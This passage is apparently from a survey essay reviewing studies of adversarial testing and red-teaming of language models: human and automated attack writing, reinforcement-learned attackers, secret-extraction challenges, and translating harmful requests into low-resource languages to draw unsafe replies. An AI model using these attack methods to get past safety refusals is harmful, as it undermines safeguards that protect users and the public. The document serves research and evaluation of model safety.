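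By Guo's formula, the remaining failures are weaker evidence about the models than the early ones were, because disputed answers can account for more of them. From an audit of 200 questions, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the exam's answers. o1 failed 92% of the questions, so disputed answers could account for at most 17% of its failures. Claude Fable 5.2 fails about 26%, so they could account for up to 60% of its failures. The actual shares could be lower, because a disputed answer isn't necessarily wrong and a model may give the expected one anyway.

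### Whether the failures make good training data

If the failures testers find reflect general weaknesses, training a model on them should also improve its results on other tests. Training should help only on tests written in the same way if the failures are mostly peculiar to one model or one group of testers. Two controlled experiments compared training on adversarial data with training on ordinary data, and their results seem at first to disagree.

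In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) spent about $50,000 over seven months, including pilot studies. They randomly assigned online workers to three groups. One tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, a similar model, and the third wrote questions with no model to beat. All workers wrote five questions per passage. The passages came from the same pool, and each was the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned 75 cents per passage, plus 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

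Random assignment matters because people who volunteer to fool a model may differ from those who don't. When people are assigned randomly, differences between the groups' questions come from the task they were given.

The researchers then built three equal training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the same passages. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second was a random sample of all the questions the same group had written, including those that had not fooled BERT. The third contained questions from the workers who had no model to beat. The table shows the percentage of questions that RoBERTa answered exactly right after training on each set.

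| Training questions | Adversarial test written against RoBERTa | DROP (arithmetic) | BioASQ (biomedicine) | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that fooled BERT | 21.9 | 34.1 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 37.0 |
| All attempts to fool BERT | 21.3 | 38.1 | 40.4 | 39.5 | 43.3 |
| Ordinary questions | 12.8 | 24.4 | 41.3 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on the adversarial test, which other researchers had collected earlier. It usually worsened results on the 12 other datasets, which include the last four in the table. When Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, ordinary questions led to significantly better results on nine of the 12, and by more than ten points on six. DROP was an exception for RoBERTa, but its creators had also collected it adversarially. Training on the new questions together with 23,100 existing ones, instead of on the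 new ones alone, made the losses smaller.

The questions suggest a reason. In samples of 1,130, 148 of the ordinary writers' questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, and the workers learned not to ask about them. They asked for more numerical reasoning, which fits the better results on DROP. Tedeschi and colleagues warn in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that adversarial examples can overemphasise rare cases and concentrate on a few properties of the target. A model trained on such examples gets fewer of the ordinary questions that make up most other tests.

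Questions from all the attempts usually made better training data than only those that had fooled the model. The questions that fooled it were presumably the most skewed. They may also have contained more mistakes, because validators checked only about a fifth of the questions, and a model's correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong.

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, studied what would happen if the testing went on much longer. Years of full-scale testing were impractical, so they limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books. Workers wrote statements, and the target model predicted whether each one followed from its paragraph. One group worked against a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the data that group had produced. A second worked against a model that never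 changed, and a third had no model. Each group wrote 550 statements in each of 20 rounds. At least three other workers checked each statement, and about 7,000 per group remained.

For the final test, the researchers and other specialists wrote 1,000 statements about the same ten paragraphs without interacting with a model, and kept 979 after checking that people agreed on the answers. Writing the statements without a model keeps the test from favoring adversarial data.

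Ordinary data gave better results for the first four rounds, but its gains then levelled off while adversarial data kept helping. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa trained on statements from the retrained model's group reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than RoBERTa trained on ordinary statements, which implies about 79% accuracy for the latter. Training on data from the group with the unchanging model gave a result between the two. People scored 93.2%. A different model, ALBERT, also did best with data from the retrained model's group (85.8%, against 83.1% with ordinary data).

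Retraining the model gave workers a reason to look for something new. They fooled it less and less often, and their sentences became more complex from round to round, which didn't happen in the other two groups. By the end, their statements used a wider range of word pairs than ordinary statements and contained fewer accidental clues. A model given the statement without the paragraph chose the right answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for ordinary statements.

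These results conflict less with those of Kaushik and colleagues than they seem to. Kaushik's workers faced a model that never changed, and the training sets held only three or four questions per passage, while the final training sets in the later experiment held about 700 statements per paragraph. In both experiments, models trained on few examples did better with ordinary data, probably because a model has to learn the common cases before it can benefit from the rare ones. With many examples, the ordinary writers begin to repeat themselves, while the adversarial writers have had time to cover a wider range of cases.

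The tests also measured different things. The 26% reduction in errors was on new statements about the same ten paragraphs. When Wallace and colleagues ran the final models on two other inference datasets, adversarial data neither helped nor hurt. So neither experiment found that fixing one model's failures made it generally better on unfamiliar material. Wallace and colleagues hope that many rounds over many more paragraphs would do that, but didn't test it. Collecting that much data would also be expensive, because each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one.

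## Language models as assistants to testers or in place of them

Much of the cost of adversarial testing is the time people spend on unsuccessful attempts. A language model can do some of this work by suggesting edits, listing things to test, writing attacks or judging replies. But finding failures at a lower cost isn't enough to make this help worthwhile, because the assisting model may just find the same kinds of failure faster, and its choices may be as skewed as a human tester's.

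### Suggestions that testers can change

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) gave testers an assistant that drafted questions. The testers were online workers who read a Wikipedia passage, wrote five questions about it, and highlighted the words that answered each one. They earned a bonus for each valid failure by the target model, a version of ELECTRA that led the Dynabench ranking at the time. After a worker highlighted an answer, the assistant could suggest a question, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. In some groups, it also suggested the answer.

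The researchers randomly assigned workers to 20 versions of the task and collected 2,000 validated questions from each. Some versions first showed the drafts that the assistant rated most probable, while others first showed the drafts that ELECTRA had answered worst. The assistant in the table below was trained on questions that earlier testers wrote to fool other models.

| Help for the tester | Median seconds per question | Valid failures | Seconds per valid failure |
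|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.86% | 4,863 |
| Questions, most probable first | 54.2 | 3.09% | 2,458 |
| Questions, ELECTRA's worst first | 63.9 | 6.30% | 1,262 |
| Questions and answers, most probable first | 38.5 | 5.63% | 988 |
| Questions and answers, ELECTRA's worst first | 44.2 | 9.46% | 668 |

With the most effective help, workers took 11 minutes to find each valid failure instead of 81, mostly because a larger share of their attempts succeeded. In six of the nine versions that suggested only questions, workers took longer per question than those with no help, perhaps because they had to read and correct difficult drafts. Workers were faster than those with no help in all six versions that also suggested answers.

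Another group of workers was not asked to fool a model. Their assistant had learned only from ordinary questions, but it showed them the drafts that ELECTRA had answered worst first. Of the questions they wrote, 4.02% were valid failures, more than twice the rate of unassisted workers who were trying to fool ELECTRA. These workers didn't need beliefs about where ELECTRA was weak, because a program had already tested the drafts on ELECTRA and the workers only had to turn them into sound questions.

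The assistant's drafts still reflect its training data, so the one in the table, which imitated earlier testers, could pass on their beliefs about where models fail. The training results are consistent with this. Bartolo and colleagues trained new models on the questions from each group and tested them on questions that people had written to fool BERT, a kind the assistant had learned from. Models trained on the best assisted set scored 6.1 points higher than those trained on the unassisted adversarial set. But on a broader collection of datasets, all 15 assisted adversarial sets led to lower scores than the unassisted one (54.5 to 58.4, against 58.8). Many of those differences are small, and Bartolo and colleagues didn't measure variety directly, but there is no sign that the suggestions made the questions more varied.

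A program can also choose where to edit and leave the wording to a person. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) describes a system that marks up to five words in a film review and suggests replacements for each. The tester can pick one or type something else. One review mentions four friends on a road trip with all the Pabst Blue Ribbon beer they can drink. The program changed "Blue" to "disconsolate", while a person changed "Blue Ribbon" to "cheap". Both edits changed the classifier's output from positive to negative, but only the person's edit makes sense.

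You and Lowd tried the system on themselves and produced 532 examples. Their unassisted attacks succeeded least often, while their assisted attacks succeeded almost as often as the program's, with fewer queries but more effort. The evidence is weak because they wrote and rated the examples themselves and had not yet run their full user study. Testers who use the system also rely on the program instead of their own guesses to find the classifier's weak points, so they probably won't test words that the program doesn't mark.

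### Ideas for what to test

A suggested edit is useful once a tester has decided what to test. Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Testers' Biases*, built a tool called Weaver to help with that decision. The tester enters a topic, such as "online toxicity", and a language model lists related concepts by answering 25 kinds of question about it, such as what types there are and what motivates it. The full list is too long to read, so Weaver starts by showing ten concepts. It looks for the selection $G'$ with the highest value of

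$$w_E(G') + \alpha\, w_V(G'),$$

where $w_E$ adds up the differences in meaning between the selected concepts, $w_V$ adds up their relevance to the topic, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Relevance alone might produce ten versions of the most obvious idea, and difference alone might produce ten ideas unrelated to the topic.

Twenty graduate students tested how well ChatGPT judges people's stances on feminism and climate change, each using Weaver for one topic but not the other. With or without Weaver, another language model suggested individual test cases. With Weaver, students identified 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these covered 47.7% more clusters of similar ideas. Without it, they increasingly returned to clusters they had already covered.

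Students found about 11 failures in 25 minutes with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect Weaver to help testers find more failures in longer sessions, when those without it would run out of ideas, but they didn't test this. A researcher would learn more from eleven failures spread over many topics than from eleven of one kind. The evidence that Weaver increased variety is that 76% of the students agreed it had helped them find more varied failures.

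Weaver also had its own biases. Students who used it paid more attention to violence but rarely considered science and engineering, which others did think of. Yang and colleagues suspect that the suggestions anchored them. The researchers checked Weaver's coverage by comparing its concepts with four lists from earlier documents and studies and from the students who worked without it. Weaver's concepts included 91% of those on the lists, so it covers most of what people already think of. The comparison can't reveal concepts that both people and the model miss.

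The tester's beliefs still matter because the tester chooses the starting topic. A developer who used Weaver to test a program that explains code found Weaver's first suggestions too generic. They became useful after the developer specified novice programmers and data visualisation.

### Programs write the attacks and people check them

When a program writes the attacks, testers' pay adds almost nothing to the cost of a valid failure. Most of the remaining cost is $v/q$, the cost of checking one apparent failure divided by the share that human validators confirm. If that share is low, the validators spend most of their time rejecting bad examples.

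The share of automatically generated texts that pass human checks can be very low. Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, cite the experience of the team behind the AdvGLUE benchmark, which found that about 90% of the texts from its 14 automated attacks either had changed in meaning or divided the people checking them. Cao and colleagues had similar trouble in Tibetan. They first used a program to discard texts with large changes, then kept only those that all three human judges rated at least 4 out of 5 for closeness to the original.

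In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) confirmed an even lower share of automatically flagged cases for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They started with 97 harmful requests, of which each model refused more than 95%. A program produced 1,836 altered versions, and automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original but seemed to comply with an altered version. The researchers read these cases to check that the altered request was still harmful and that the model had complied, and they confirmed 19 (6.1%).

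At that rate, someone has to check about 16 apparent failures to find one valid failure. At 25 cents per check, as in the film-review experiment, each valid failure would cost about $4, though reading a chat model's reply probably takes longer than rating a film review. Anyone who relied on the classifiers alone would have reported about 16 times as many failures as there were.

People who check only the replies a classifier flags can correct its false alarms, but they never see a harmful reply that it labels as a refusal. Researchers can lower the threshold for flagging to catch more harmful replies, but people then have more false alarms to check. In the interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, one researcher complained that an automated judge could give the same prompt different scores, and most interviewees still trusted human judgement more.

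Moshood and colleagues also found a way to expose gaps in what automated tests cover. They read the two models' system cards, in which developers describe a model's risks and expected behaviour, and identified 56 claims about safety. People could test 29 of these by prompting the model, but the benchmark that supplied the 97 requests had a relevant prompt for only 17. The benchmark would have left the other 12 untested, even if its general categories seemed to cover them. This method still depends on the developers' beliefs, because it misses any harm that neither system card mentions.

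### Models testing models without people

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used no people to write the questions or judge the replies. They gave DeepMind's language model Gopher a one-line prompt for a list of questions to ask someone, and it wrote 500,000 questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A classifier labelled 3.7% of the chatbot's replies offensive, which gave 18,444 apparent failures. No human testing project could have written so many questions at a reasonable price.

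Gopher's questions also led to failures that an earlier collection of human attacks had missed. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases in the chatbot's replies that were most likely to be part of something offensive, and 37 of them never appeared in the human collection. People had often tried to provoke a chatbot, and 36% of their opening questions were offensive, compared with 2.3% of Gopher's. Gopher's harmless questions about embarrassing moments or favourite things also drew offensive replies. Some of the extra variety may be due only to Gopher asking more questions, since the human collection had just 2,598 opening questions.

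The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward Gopher for questions that drew offensive replies. The most successful version drew such replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Most were variations of one question that often worked, which asked what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in newer models. One language model learned to attack another, with a reward for success and none for variety, while its opponent learned to refuse. After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Let $d_b(u)$ be the average difference in meaning between the attacks for request $b$ after $u$ updates. The share of the original variety that remained was

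$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}.$$

After 24 updates, the three runs had kept 63%, 61% and 63% of their variety. In two of them, variety rose well above its starting level before falling. Over the same period, the attacker's first-try success rate against an unchanging opponent rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

The attacker behaved as the earlier calculation predicts for a tester who is paid for each failure and earns nothing extra for finding a new kind of failure. The experiment used small open models, and Tava chose the stopping point after seeing that variety had fallen, which could exaggerate the result. Differences in wording and meaning are also an imperfect measure of variety, because two very different prompts may exploit the same weakness.

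Models can have blind spots without any such training, as Llama 3.3 did when it tried to make true stories look false to the lie detector. Even so, the low price of using models will tempt people to replace human testers with them. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes a fully automated run that cost $116, took about 15 hours and produced two sets of 200 attack prompts with no human annotation. At the $12.40 an hour used earlier for the film-review workers, $116 would pay one person for just over nine hours.

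### People and programs on the same challenges

The largest comparison of human and automated attacks comes from Crucible, an online platform for AI hacking challenges. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. A typical challenge is to make a chatbot reveal a secret string, so the platform can check success automatically. All the paper's authors work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible.

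Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried when they automated some or all of their attempts, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand. The median time to solve a challenge was 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand. Mulla and colleagues describe the manual solutions as 5.2 times faster, although the ratio of these medians is nearly eight.

Users chose their own methods, which makes the comparisons of speed and success rate unreliable. As Mulla and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely write a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, so manual solutions look fast. People who write programs are also probably more skilled or persistent than the average user, which would raise the success rate of automated testing. The researchers also inferred the method from users' behaviour, and their first step labelled any session of ten or fewer queries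 as manual, so a user who gave up after three tries would usually count as a failure of manual testing.

Automated sessions also averaged far more queries than manual ones, 472.5 compared with eight. If every query had an independent 1% chance of success, a session of eight queries would succeed about 8% of the time and a session of 472 about 99%. The actual gap in success rates was much smaller, so either each automated query was much less effective or users saved automation for harder challenges.

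Mulla and colleagues recommend that people think of promising attacks and use programs to try many variations of them. This seems sensible, but their data don't show that it works better than automation alone. Users who combined manual and automated sessions solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who used only automation solved 76.9%. Users may have turned to a second method mainly when the first had failed, which would make the combination look worse than it is.

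### What the list of harms leaves out

Crucible's designers have already decided what counts as a failure. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that studies like this one therefore measure only half of the job. A program can search a given list of harms more thoroughly than people can, but it won't detect that a harm is missing from the list. That takes someone who knows a place where the harm occurs.

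Gaikwad compares this with the history of cryptography. For about two decades, academic researchers judged systems by the security of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud at cash machines and found that criminals exploited faulty installation and human procedures, and almost never broke the mathematics. Faster code-breaking programs would not have found those weaknesses, because nobody had programmed them to search there.

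To see whether current tests have a similar gap, Gaikwad machine-translated 75 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave no unsafe responses to the 75 English requests. It gave 35 unsafe responses to the 375 translated ones (9.3%), between five and eight in each language.

The test involved only one small model. Another small model judged the responses, and no native speaker checked its verdicts, so some of the 35 failures may be mistakes in judging or translation. The 375 requests were the same 75 in five languages, so they aren't independent, and the paper's p-value of 0.0013 makes the difference look more certain than it is. Zero failures in 75 English requests is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 4%. Still, the result was in the same direction in all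 five languages.

If the difference is real, it shows that an English list can miss failures, but not that a program could never discover the omission. Gaikwad chose the languages, and the automated test then took about two hours on a laptop. A stricter test would give a program an English-centred list and see whether it finds harms specific to other cultures as often as local testers do. Gaikwad accepts that if it did, the result would count against the argument.

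Other experiments suggest that a model can add to a list when asked. Weaver did this with concepts, and Perez and colleagues did it with groups of people. They started from 31 groups and had Gopher generate 10,000 group names to see which groups the chatbot discussed offensively. The names included gnomes and people who like brunch, so a person still had to decide which groups mattered. Gaikwad's argument therefore applies best to programs that only search for the harms they are given.

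Developers could also fill gaps in their tests after a model's release by adding the failures described in incident reports. Gaikwad replies that incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so they tend to leave out the same people the original tests did.

The evidence that the lists have gaps is stronger than the evidence that programs can't find those gaps. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) classifies attacks by aim and general method, which gives 24 combinations. The six public benchmarks it examines have no standard test for at least 18 of these, though companies' private tests may cover some of them. Separate teams built three of the benchmarks, but all three concentrate on the same few combinations, possibly because those attacks are the best known. Running more programs on all three would mostly repeat the same tests.

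### The instructions still come from people

People also write an automated attacker's instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. Some left the attacker to decide what was harmful, while others gave detailed categories of harm.

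The researchers then ran a simulation in which, for each target model, only the instructions changed. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human testers. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version and used them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in total. A third model judged the replies, and 20,812 were usable.

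Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions explicitly defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, while a definition may trigger refusals. But the examples and definitions were already part of the five original sets of instructions, so something else in those texts could explain the differences.

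The researchers controlled how precisely the instructions named the harm. The success rate was 18.3% when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% at the middle level of detail and 17.3% at the most specific level. For physical harm, success fell as the instructions became more specific, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions worked best.

The kind of harm named in the instructions affected attack success nearly as much as the target model did. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target. If two reports give different attack success rates but leave out their instructions, a reader can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

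Because the attackers were models, these results are only indirect evidence about people. Language models can react strongly to small changes in wording that a person might ignore, and people might get bored with an example and try something else. Giving the same 45 versions to human testers would show whether examples help them too, but the researchers would need to record what each person tried as well as how often it worked. Testers who mostly copied the examples could find more failures while exploring fewer kinds of failure.
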